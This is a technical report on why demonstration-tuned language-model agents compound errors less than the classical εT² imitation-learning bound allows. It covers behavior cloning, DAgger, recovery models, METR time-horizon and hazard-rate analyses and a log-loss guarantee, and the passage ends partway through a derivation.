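# Why pretrained language-model agents often compound errors less than classical imitation bounds allow

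## The classical bound on imitation errors and what it assumes

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions from recordings of an expert making them. Researchers have used it since the late 1980s to steer vehicles, and more recently to turn language models into agents, which are programs that work on a task over many turns by issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. They usually start with a language model pretrained on a very large body of text and train it further on transcripts of an expert at work. This report calls the result a demonstration-tuned agent.

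In theory, an agent that copies an expert almost perfectly at each step can still accumulate errors in proportion to the square of the task's length, because a single mistake may carry it into situations the expert never demonstrated. Language-model agents tuned on demonstrations often do better than this worst case, but they also fail in ways that resemble it. Explaining this requires stating the theory precisely and then asking whether it applies to these agents, whether their errors stay below its bound, and, if so, whether pretraining is the reason.

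### Behavior cloning and covariate shift

When a coding agent repairs a failing test in a software project, the *state* at each turn is everything the agent has seen and done so far: the task description, every command it has issued, and all the output it has received. Its *action* is its next command or edit. A *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions, and for a language-model agent the policy is the model. The *expert* is whoever produced the demonstrations, such as a skilled programmer or a stronger model, and the theory treats it as another policy. Each step has a *cost* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible. The *horizon*, written T (some authors write H), is the number of decisions in the task, here the number of turns. Theorists compare the agent with the expert by their expected total cost over all T steps.

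Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from recordings. A trainer collects pairs of states and expert actions, then uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the action from the state. The policy never acts during training, so it isn't trained on the consequences of its own mistakes.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the examples a predictor will face come from the same distribution as the examples it trained on. A photo classifier satisfies this assumption because its label for one photo doesn't affect which photo comes next. An agent can break it because its actions affect what it sees next. Suppose the expert in the demonstrations always found the right file before editing, but the agent edits the wrong one. The next test run prints an error that appears in no demonstration, and the agent must now choose an action after a history unlike any in its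 training data. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the agent's own actions lead to is called *covariate shift*.

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, the roboticist Bagnell (2015) traces both the method and the problem to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work, in which a small neural network learned to steer a van from camera images and a human driver's steering angles. Bagnell then describes a simpler version, a video-game kart that learns steering from a person's laps and soon drives off the road. The kart predicted the driver's steering well wherever the driver had been, but sooner or later it made a small error, drifted toward the edge of the track and received images that were rare in its training data because the driver had stayed in the middle. The learner was not too simple for the job, since a linear predictor can do it, and it had not merely memorized its training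 laps, since its error on held-out laps was close to its training error. Training on more laps did not help either.

### Deriving the bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost of following a cloned policy instead of the expert. Let ε be the rate at which the cloned policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Over a task of T steps, the extra cost is guaranteed only to be at most εT², whereas one would hope for about εT, the error rate times the number of steps.

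Let eₜ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t, in the state where the expert would be at that step. The probabilities e₁, e₂, …, e_T average ε, so they add up to εT.

If the policy and the expert start in the same state, and every random event in the environment turns out the same for both, they remain in the same state as long as they choose the same actions. The policy's first departure from the expert therefore happens in a state that the expert visits, so the probability that it happens at step t is at most e_t.

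What happens after the departure? The error rate ε contains no information about that, because it averages over the expert's states and the policy has just left them. So assume the worst: the policy pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every step after it, while the expert would have paid nothing. That makes T − t + 1 expensive steps. Multiply each probability by its price and add:

extra cost ≤ e₁·T + e₂·(T − 1) + … + e_T·1 ≤ T·(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = εT²

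With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy disagrees with the expert 0.1 times per task on average, yet the bound on its extra cost is 10. Doubling the horizon raises the bound to 40. If the disagreements are spread evenly over the steps, the middle expression in the formula equals εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) adds that, because a policy can lose at most 1 per step, its extra cost is at most the smaller of T and εT², up to a constant factor.

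*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), from a Harvard course, gives a second proof that shows more clearly where the square comes from. The performance gap between the expert and the policy equals a sum over the steps of the expert's path. Each term is the loss from taking the policy's action at that step instead of the expert's, with the policy choosing every action afterwards. The policy disagrees with the expert εT times along that path on average, and each disagreement can lose up to T, which gives a bound of εT². The first factor of T is the number of steps at which the policy can err, which no agent that works for T turns can avoid. The second is the loss from a single error, which equals T only if the agent never gets back to useful work.

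### An example that reaches the limit

Janson's lecture gives a three-state example in which the expected loss is close to the classical bound. From the start state, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one. Each step in the good state earns a reward of 1, and the bad state earns nothing. The expert goes straight to the good state and stays there for the remaining T − 1 steps. The cloned policy does the same, except that with probability εT it goes to the bad state on the first step and then keeps choosing the action that holds it there.

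On the expert's states, this policy errs at only one of the T steps, and there with probability εT, so its average error rate is exactly ε. Its expected loss is the probability of that error times the T − 1 it loses afterwards, or εT(T − 1). For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, it has a 10% chance of losing 99, which averages 9.9 against a limit of 10. Its behavior in the bad state adds nothing to its training error, because the expert never enters that state and no recording of the expert could reveal the fault.

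Predicting a sequence can produce the same growth with no physical environment at all. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case due to Matti Kääriäinen in which a predictor trains with the correct previous output as its input and then, at test time, has to rely on its own. Its expected number of mistakes is

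T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 4.7 for ε = 0.001 and T = 100. The formula is what one gets for a two-valued sequence where each output depends on the one before: a wrong output makes all later ones wrong until a second slip happens to flip them back. This is closer to the situation of a language model, which also trains on correct text and then continues from its own.

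Quadratic error can arise in two ways, and Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, gives a toy environment for each. In Loop, which has the same shape as Janson's example, an expert in the bad state would walk back to the good one, but the cloned policy stays because it never saw a demonstration of how to return. In Cliff, the bad state has no exit, so knowing exactly what the expert would do there doesn't help. A cloned policy can lose on the order of εT² in both. Teaching the agent how to behave after a mistake can help in Loop but not in Cliff. For example, a coding agent can revert a bad edit, as in Loop, but it may have no way to restore files that it deleted without a backup, as in Cliff.

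Rajaraman and colleagues raise a fair objection to examples of this type. The example shows that *some* policy with error rate ε loses that much, but not that training would ever produce such a policy. They point out that in the environment from Ross and Bagnell's original paper, behavior cloning makes no errors after seeing a single expert trajectory. They therefore asked what the best possible learner can achieve from N demonstrations in an environment with |S| states, and found that the worst-case loss still grows with the square of T. For any learner there is an environment where it loses at least about |S|T²/N, and behavior cloning from a deterministic expert does no worse than that in any environment, up to a constant.

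The proof assumes that in a state no demonstration reached, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or what its own actions would lead to. It can only choose arbitrarily, so in the worst-case environment that choice causes losses for the rest of the task. When the same authors gave the learner exact knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, they found an algorithm whose loss grows as T^1.5 instead of T^2, at least for deterministic experts. Prior knowledge about unvisited states can therefore slow the growth in loss even when the demonstrations stay the same.

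The lower bound applies only loosely to language models. It concerns environments with a finite list of states and a learner that may have to treat each one separately. A coding agent whose state is its whole history almost never sees the same state twice. A few turns into a new project, even an agent that has made no mistakes is reading a history that no demonstration contains word for word, so any demonstration-tuned agent that finishes a task must be generalizing across histories. The worst-case bound does not establish whether this generalization extends to histories that contain a botched edit.

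### What it means to come in under the limit

The bound is an upper limit on loss. Where the limit is 10, a policy that loses 0.15 is consistent with it, and so is the policy in Janson's example, which loses 9.9. An agent therefore can't refute the theorem by performing well. A loss above εT² would be strange, and the most likely explanation would be that somebody had measured ε wrongly. "Agents beat the bound" can therefore only mean that the worst case predicts their losses poorly. The interesting question is which feature of the worst case they lack.

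Even that weaker claim takes some care, partly because ε counts every disagreement with the expert, and many disagreements are harmless. If the expert lists a directory before opening a file and the agent opens the file directly, that counts as an error even though the work is no worse. Suppose an agent differs harmlessly from the expert on 5% of turns. Over 100 turns, εT² is 500, but the agent can fail on at most 100 turns, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound is informative only when ε is smaller than 1/T, so an agent that disagrees with its expert more often than that and still performs well has only beaten an uninformative bound.

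The derivation above compares single actions, which suits an expert that always does the same thing in the same state. For an expert whose actions vary, Rajaraman and colleagues replace the rate of disagreement with the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions), and the bound is still quadratic. They also show that this distance is hard to make small with a limited number of demonstrations, so a guarantee based on it is looser than it needs to be.

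The second factor of T comes from the assumption that a derailed agent can incur a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Many tests of coding agents instead give a single pass-or-fail mark at the end, so the total cost is at most 1. Replacing T − t + 1 with 1 in the same derivation limits the extra failure rate to εT. A failure rate that grows in proportion to the horizon on such a benchmark is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the agent has beaten the quadratic bound, which applies to cost summed over steps.

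Bagnell adds that T need not be the literal number of decisions. He advises reading it as an *effective* horizon, because the harm from a mistake depends on how long its effects can propagate. A kart that spins out and is back in the middle of the track five seconds later has a short effective horizon, however long the race.

### How DAgger closes the gap

One way to learn what the expert would do in the learner's states is to ask the expert about them. Ross and Bagnell first did this one step at a time. They train a policy for the first decision, let it act, then have the expert take over and train a second policy on what the expert does from there, and so on for each later step. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of state it will meet. The scheme removes the quadratic growth wherever the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little further loss, but it needs T separate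 policies, which makes it impractical for long tasks.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, needs only one. Ross and colleagues start with ordinary behavior cloning, then let the cloned policy act and record the states it reaches. For each state, the expert supplies the action it would have taken. The policy does not carry out these corrections during the run. Instead, they join all the earlier examples in the dataset, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. If the learner tends to drift toward the edge of the track, the dataset soon fills with the expert's advice on what to do there.

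After enough rounds, DAgger is guaranteed to produce at least one policy whose extra cost is at most about μTε. Here μ (written u by Ross and colleagues) is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back to normal within a few steps, μ is small and the bound grows linearly with T. If a mistake can't be undone, as in Cliff, μ is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger's guarantee is therefore consistent with the finding by Rajaraman and colleagues that asking the expert for help does not improve the worst case, because their worst case includes environments in which help comes too late.

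In DAgger's guarantee, ε is the error of the best available policy on the combined data. This data includes the unusual states the learner reached, where the right action may be harder to predict than in the expert's own states. As Bagnell puts it, either the enlarged prediction problem becomes too hard to learn, or one of the policies does well over the whole task. The formal result also requires a strongly convex loss or a learning method with a comparable guarantee, and nobody has proved that training a large neural network meets either condition.

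In experiments with the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, all the methods used the same linear controller and image features, so only the data differed. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The cloned controller fell several times a lap (Bagnell recalls three or four), and further laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because the expert's laps were all much alike. DAgger gathered one lap of data per round, about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds its controller no longer fell.

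In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned player had no examples of standing right up against one and got stuck there, pressing forward. DAgger's players also reached these positions, but they received the expert's advice for them and learned to get free. The better players covered about 3,000 units of distance on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

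Compounding errors did much less damage in a third test, where the task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous guess as a clue to the next letter. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%, so compounding had lowered accuracy by just under two percentage points. Ross and colleagues note that only a small part of the input, the previous letter, depends on what the policy did earlier. The image of the current letter doesn't, so it helps the model recover from earlier mistakes. A policy suffers more from its own mistakes when more of its input depends on its earlier actions. For a coding agent that share is large, since its history consists mostly of its own commands and their results. But the task description and the actual contents of the files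 also remain available, and they play a role similar to that of the letter's image.

### A two-state illustration

The derivation assumed the worst possible outcome at every step after the first mistake. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates what changes when that assumption fails, and where each proposed explanation fits.

The agent is either on track or off track. When it is on track, it has probability ε at each step of making a mistake that puts it off track. When it is off track, it makes another mistake with probability δ at each step and gets back on track with probability r. Every mistake counts as 1.

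If an agent's state is its whole history, a mistake stays in that state, so the agent never literally returns to a state that the expert visited. Here, "back on track" means only that the agent's error rate has fallen back to ε. A coding agent that has reverted its bad edit and rerun the tests may well meet this condition, but that depends on how the mistake still in its history affects the language model's later outputs.

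Suppose first that the agent never returns and does everything wrong while off track, so that r = 0 and δ = 1. This is the classical worst case, with the same chance ε of going off track at each step. The chance of having gone off track by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, or roughly εt, and summing over all T steps gives about εT²/2 expected mistakes. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the exact sum is 4.9.

Now suppose that return is easy. The agent still slips about εT times. After each slip it spends 1/r steps off track on average, and it makes δ/r further mistakes in that time. The expected total is about

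εT(1 + δ/r)

With δ = 0.1 and r = 0.2, a slip leads on average to five steps off track and half a further mistake, so the expected total over 100 steps is 0.15 mistakes. This total is smaller than before by a factor of more than 30, although the on-track error rate is unchanged, and it now grows linearly with T. The quantity 1/r corresponds to Bagnell's effective horizon, and the approximation holds as long as 1/r is small compared with T.

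Some mistakes, however, cannot be undone. Suppose a share q of the slips are irreversible, meaning that every later step counts as a mistake whatever the agent does. This adds about qεT²/2 to the expected number of mistakes. With q = 5%, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the addition is 0.25, which raises the total from 0.15 to about 0.4. The irreversible slips, one in twenty, therefore account for more than half of the expected mistakes. The table gives the expected number of mistakes at several horizons, all with ε = 0.001.

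| Turns (T) | Never returns (δ = 1, r = 0) | Returns easily (δ = 0.1, r = 0.2) | Returns easily, but 5% of slips are irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 41 | 0.45 | 2.7 |

In the last column, the quadratic term overtakes the linear one at T = 60. In general, the two are equal at T = 2(1 + δ/r)/q, which does not depend on ε. An agent that slips half as often halves both terms and reaches the crossover at the same horizon. Better recovery makes the crossover come earlier, at T = 40 when δ = 0, because reversible mistakes add less to the linear term. Only a smaller q delays it by much. On a short benchmark, an agent's errors can therefore look linear because the quadratic term is still too small to notice.

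The proposed explanations for why demonstration-tuned agents do well involve different parameters. Pretraining mainly affects δ, because a model that has read many accounts of people debugging their mistakes may act sensibly in states its demonstrations never reached. Recovery from mistakes visible in the context affects r. The environment determines q and the penalty for a single mistake, which the mathematical model fixed at 1 but which may be far lower where a wrong command merely wastes a turn. The training loss affects ε and how ε changes as the demonstrations get longer. DAgger improves δ and r by supplying the expert's advice off track, but it does not change q.

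The division is rough. Pretraining surely lowers ε too, and perhaps raises r. A lower ε improves the agent at every horizon, but the classical bound already accounts for this because ε is one of its two inputs. To show that pretraining helps an agent escape the worst case, one has to show that it changes what happens after the first mistake.

A score at a single horizon does not show whether an agent recovers from its mistakes. Compare two agents with ε = 0.001 and no irreversible mistakes. The first never gets back on track but errs on a tenth of its off-track steps (δ = 0.1, r = 0). The second errs on every off-track step but returns after five steps on average (δ = 1, r = 0.2). At 100 turns both make about 0.57 mistakes per task, so their scores would look the same. At 300 turns the first makes about 4.3 and the second about 1.8.

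## What success rates on longer tasks reveal about error growth

A score at one horizon doesn't show whether an agent recovers from its mistakes or makes fewer of them, so it is natural to compare scores at many horizons. Researchers have collected a lot of such data since 2025, and people on both sides of the argument cite it as evidence about compounding errors, but it has less bearing on the quadratic bound than one might expect.

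### Multiplying per-step success rates

In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that errors must overwhelm a language model on long outputs. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result, a T-step output is correct with probability p^T. For p = 0.99, that probability is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to draw a more hopeful conclusion. Solving p^T = s for T gives the longest task that the model completes with success rate s:

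H = ln(s)/ln(p)

At a success rate of s = 50%, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 0.999 gives 693. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer, so a benchmark of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

Both uses of the formula assume that p stays the same at every step, regardless of what happened before, and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and in their controlled task the per-step error rate rises as the task goes on.

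A success rate of p^T over T steps implies slower error growth than the quadratic bound allows. With ε = 1 − p, the failure rate is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which never exceeds εT, the limit that applies when a run is graded once as pass or fail. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the failure rate is 9.5% and the limit is 10%.

### METR's time horizons

The largest body of data comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They measured each task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. For most tasks METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed, and for the rest it relies on estimates. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits a curve to the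 results:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply that rate falls. The predicted rate is 50% at t = h, so METR calls h the agent's 50% *time horizon*.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. Lee (2026) lists METR's estimates for successive models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. They range from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could bound its ability. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warns in *Task-Completion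 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current 228 tasks.

Estimates for newer models are less direct. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites one by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from a general capability index to get 30–40 hours for the strongest available models. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

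These numbers rule out a pessimistic reading of LeCun's argument in which long tasks stay permanently out of reach. They are still consistent with his formula, because a falling per-step error rate ε lengthens the horizon even if errors accumulate in the same way. Testing the formula requires looking at how each agent's success rate changes with task length.

### A half-life for agents

Survival analysis, the statistical study of time until failure, describes that shape by the *hazard rate*, which is the chance that a run fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. In the p^T model the hazard rate is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's agents behave roughly this way, with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. An agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, and doubling a task's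 length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Under the proposal, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Kwa and colleagues put the 80% horizons at a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's first published horizons were 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.18.

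Ratios below 0.32 suggest that success falls more gradually than a constant hazard predicts, but the ratios depend on the fitting method. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's original data by a different procedure and obtained β = 1.11 for GPT-5, which implies a ratio of 0.29. METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that pulls fitted parameters toward zero, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

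Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but warned that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same pattern. A constant hazard fit the agents' results well. Ord took this as a sign that a task is a chain of subtasks in which any single failure is final, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

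### What a constant hazard can hide

The inference about recovery does not hold up. Take the two-state model, in which an agent slips with probability ε per turn and a share q of its slips are irreversible, and give each run a single pass-or-fail mark. Suppose the agent repairs every reversible slip before it hands in its work. Only an irreversible slip can then fail the run, and the chance of one is about qε at each turn, so

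success ≈ (1 − qε)^T ≈ exp(−qεT)

The hazard is constant even though the agent is busy recovering, and the half-life is ln(2)/(qε). With ε = 0.02, it is about 34 turns if every slip is fatal and about 690 turns if 5% are. In the second case, a successful run of 690 turns contains on average about 13 mistakes that the agent made and repaired. (Time spent off track makes new slips slightly rarer. If each repair takes five turns, the half-life is about a tenth longer.)

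An agent that slips only once in 1,000 turns but never repairs anything has the same half-life of about 690 turns. Its success curve matches that of the error-prone agent at every length, since the curve depends only on the product qε. Telling the two apart requires examining individual runs. Kwa and colleagues read 63 transcripts of failed runs, 31 of them from GPT-4, and found that newer models were much more able to adapt after a mistake, while older ones tended to repeat the action that had failed. This is modest evidence that newer models recover better.

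The curves can't test the quadratic bound either, because it limits summed cost and METR gives each run a single score. A run that fails irrecoverably at turn 5 of 100 and one that does so at turn 95 each count as one failure, though the first wastes nineteen times as many turns. In the classical worst case, the agent's expected cost grows quadratically with T, but its success curve is still p^T, which has a constant hazard. A constant hazard therefore doesn't show whether agents stay well below the bound or come near it.

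A comparison with the bound would also require a value for ε, which METR's data do not include. The people whose completion times define the task lengths are not equivalent to the theory's expert, because they fail many of the longer tasks and the agents did not learn by copying them.

A half-life also depends on the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". In the two-state model, q is probably low for METR's tasks, and the same agent would have a shorter half-life where mistakes are harder to reverse. According to Naam, AI models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes when working inside Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the material,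 and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. But a horizon measured on one suite of tasks clearly doesn't carry over to all the other work an agent might do.

### Does the hazard fall or rise?

By early 2026, Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant hazard, after a reanalysis of METR's data replaced the exponential curve with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ). Here s sets the time scale and κ determines how the hazard changes. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant, below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) reports κ values of about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed task length doubles.

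As Ord noted in 2025, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if agents never repair their early mistakes. The curve therefore doesn't establish that agents become less likely to make errors as they go.

Suppose that each task has a constant hazard and that, at every length, half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours. The average success rate is then 73% at 30 minutes, 58% at one hour, 36% at four hours and 25% at eight. These averages imply a 27% chance of failure in the first half hour but only about a 4% chance in each half hour between hours four and eight. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

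METR's tasks differ in how reliably an agent completes them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

Zhao proved that any METR-style curve with β of 1 or less can arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. If tasks may differ in difficulty, the same curve is also compatible with a hazard that rises within every task, so the curve alone can't show how the hazard changes within a task. When Zhao simulated a mixture of constant-hazard tasks and fitted a Weibull curve to it, κ was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

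Repeated runs of the same task help because they hold its difficulty fixed. If the hazard is constant, two separate runs of a one-hour task offer as many chances to fail as one two-hour run. The probability that both runs succeed should then be about the same as the probability that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task, provided that easy and hard tasks are equally common at both lengths. If the hazard rises within a task, failure is more likely in the second hour than in the first, so the probability that both one-hour runs succeed should match the success rate on a task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task should be longer than two hours.

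For frontier models, the median estimate of the matching run was about 1.3 hours in METR's original data and about 1.4 hours in the larger suite. Both suggest a rising hazard. Zhao found no model whose 95% interval was entirely within the range for a falling hazard. For all five frontier models in the original data, the interval was entirely within the range for a rising hazard, even when Zhao paired only runs from separate batches so that a fault shared within a batch could not make the paired runs agree.

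The larger suite gives weaker support for a rising hazard. Only five of its ten frontier models allow the comparison between batches, and three of those five show the rise. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human attempts and used all pairs of runs, none of the ten models showed it.

Even the stronger result can be interpreted in two ways. It describes what happens during a task only if a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. But two-hour tasks may be harder from the first minute, in ways that the time humans take doesn't capture. Zhao acknowledges that METR's data fit this explanation as well as they fit compounding errors. The case for a falling hazard has lost its main support, and it remains unclear whether the hazard rises.

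### Human minutes and agent turns

All these hazards are rates per minute of human work, while T in the bound counts the agent's decisions. METR stresses that its horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents typically finish several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a programmer would build up piece by piece. If a task that takes a human twice as long requires only 50% more turns from the agent, a hazard that is constant per human minute is not constant per turn.

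Difficulty for an AI doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated this relation from data and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve of success rate against human time can bend for this reason alone.

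*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation of the curves, one that involves no steps, mistakes or recoveries over time. It uses a model for rating competitors, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths. If the agent's strength is its horizon h and the task's strength is its human time t, the success rate is h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β = 1. The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is close to the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and closer than the half-life model's prediction.

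### What a direct test would need

The frontier agents in METR's data learned from more than demonstrations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts. A model trained this way has practised in the states its own mistakes led to, which behavior cloning leaves out. Even if METR's agents recovered very well from mistakes, that would be weak evidence that pretraining or demonstration tuning had taught them to.

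A direct test would measure ε on held-out expert transcripts for an agent trained only on demonstrations, and score every turn of the agent's own runs. The tasks would have to be long enough to show error growth, but ε would have to be below 1/T, or the bound would not rule out any outcome. Zhao recommends running the same task repeatedly at each of several lengths, for instance by cutting a long task into nested shorter versions. Inserting errors into some of the runs would show whether the agent repairs them or goes on to make more.

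## Why training one network with log loss can avoid quadratic growth

The classical bound takes the error rate ε as given and doesn't address how small training can make it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead analyzed how much reward a cloned policy loses after training on n demonstrations. They proved that if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and one network chooses the policy's action at every step, the lost reward grows at most in proportion to the horizon T, rather than quadratically. If the total reward also has a fixed maximum, as with a single pass-or-fail mark, the lost reward need not grow with T at all. The proof does not assume pretraining or any ability to recover from mistakes.

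### Log loss scores whole demonstrations

Log loss is the standard training objective for language models. For each action in a demonstration, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to that action, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The goal of training is to find the policy with the smallest total loss over all n demonstrations.

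Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Write a demonstration as a sequence of states and actions x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, x_T, a_T. The probability that a policy π would produce exactly this run is

P(x₁) · π(a₁|x₁) · P(x₂|x₁, a₁) · π(a₂|x₂) · … · π(a_T|x_T)

The factors marked P belong to the environment and don't depend on the policy. The policy with the lowest log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded runs most probable, called the *maximum likelihood* estimate. Minimizing the summed loss on individual predictions in effect fits a probability distribution over entire runs.

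To measure how far the learner's distribution Q is from the expert's distribution P, Foster and colleagues use the *squared Hellinger distance*, a sum over all possible runs o:

D² = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))²

D² is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no run in common. If the expert always produces the same run and the learner reproduces it 90% of the time, D² is 0.103, close to the 10% chance that the learner produces a different run.

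The *policy class* Π is the set of policies that training chooses from, such as all possible settings of a network's weights, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. Foster and colleagues assume that the class contains the expert's own policy, a condition called realizability, and they keep the class finite to simplify the statement. A standard result on maximum likelihood then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

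D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the demonstrations happen to be unrepresentative. It is unrelated to the off-track error rate in the two-state model. The horizon doesn't appear, because each demonstration counts as one sample from the distribution over runs, however many actions it contains.

Let R be the range of the total reward, so that every run earns between 0 and R. For a deterministic expert, the learner's expected loss of reward is at most 4R·D². Putting the two results together gives the main guarantee:

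loss ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

### Why the change of states costs nothing

The new proof avoids the second factor of T in the classical bound by tracking only whether the expert and the learner disagree anywhere in a run.

Suppose the expert and the learner both choose an action in every state, but the environment carries out the choices of only one, the driver. As long as the two agree, the environment receives the same action whoever drives. A run on which they agree throughout is therefore equally likely with either driver, so the chance ρ of at least one disagreement is also the same.

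In Janson's three-state example with ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner has a 10% chance of heading for the bad state on the first step. If the expert chooses the actions, they can disagree only on that step, so they average 0.1 disagreements per run. If the learner chooses the actions, and the expert would have returned from the bad state, they can disagree on all 100 steps, for an average of up to 10 disagreements per run. ρ is 10% in both cases, even though the average number of disagreements can differ greatly.

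On a run without any disagreement, the learner earns what the expert would have earned. On any other run it loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most R·ρ. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D², which completes the proof. Like the classical proof, this one makes the worst-case assumption that a single wrong action can lose the entire reward.

### Where the older analysis loses a factor of T

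The inequality loss ≤ R·ρ is compatible with the classical bound. The chance of at least one disagreement, ρ, can't exceed the average number of disagreements, εT, so with R = T the inequality implies a loss of at most εT². The improvement comes from how much we can learn about ρ from n demonstrations.

The simplest case is a class that contains only deterministic policies, where training picks one that matches the expert on every recorded action. A policy that departs from the expert on a share ρ of runs has a chance of (1 − ρ)ⁿ, or at most e^(−ρn), of matching all n demonstrations. There are at most |Π| such policies, so the chance that any of them survives training is at most |Π|·e^(−ρn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ρ gives

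ρ = log(|Π|/δ)/n

The faulty policy in Janson's example departs from the expert on 10% of runs, so it has a 0.5% chance of matching all 50 demonstrations. This supports the objection by Rajaraman and colleagues that training might never produce such a policy.

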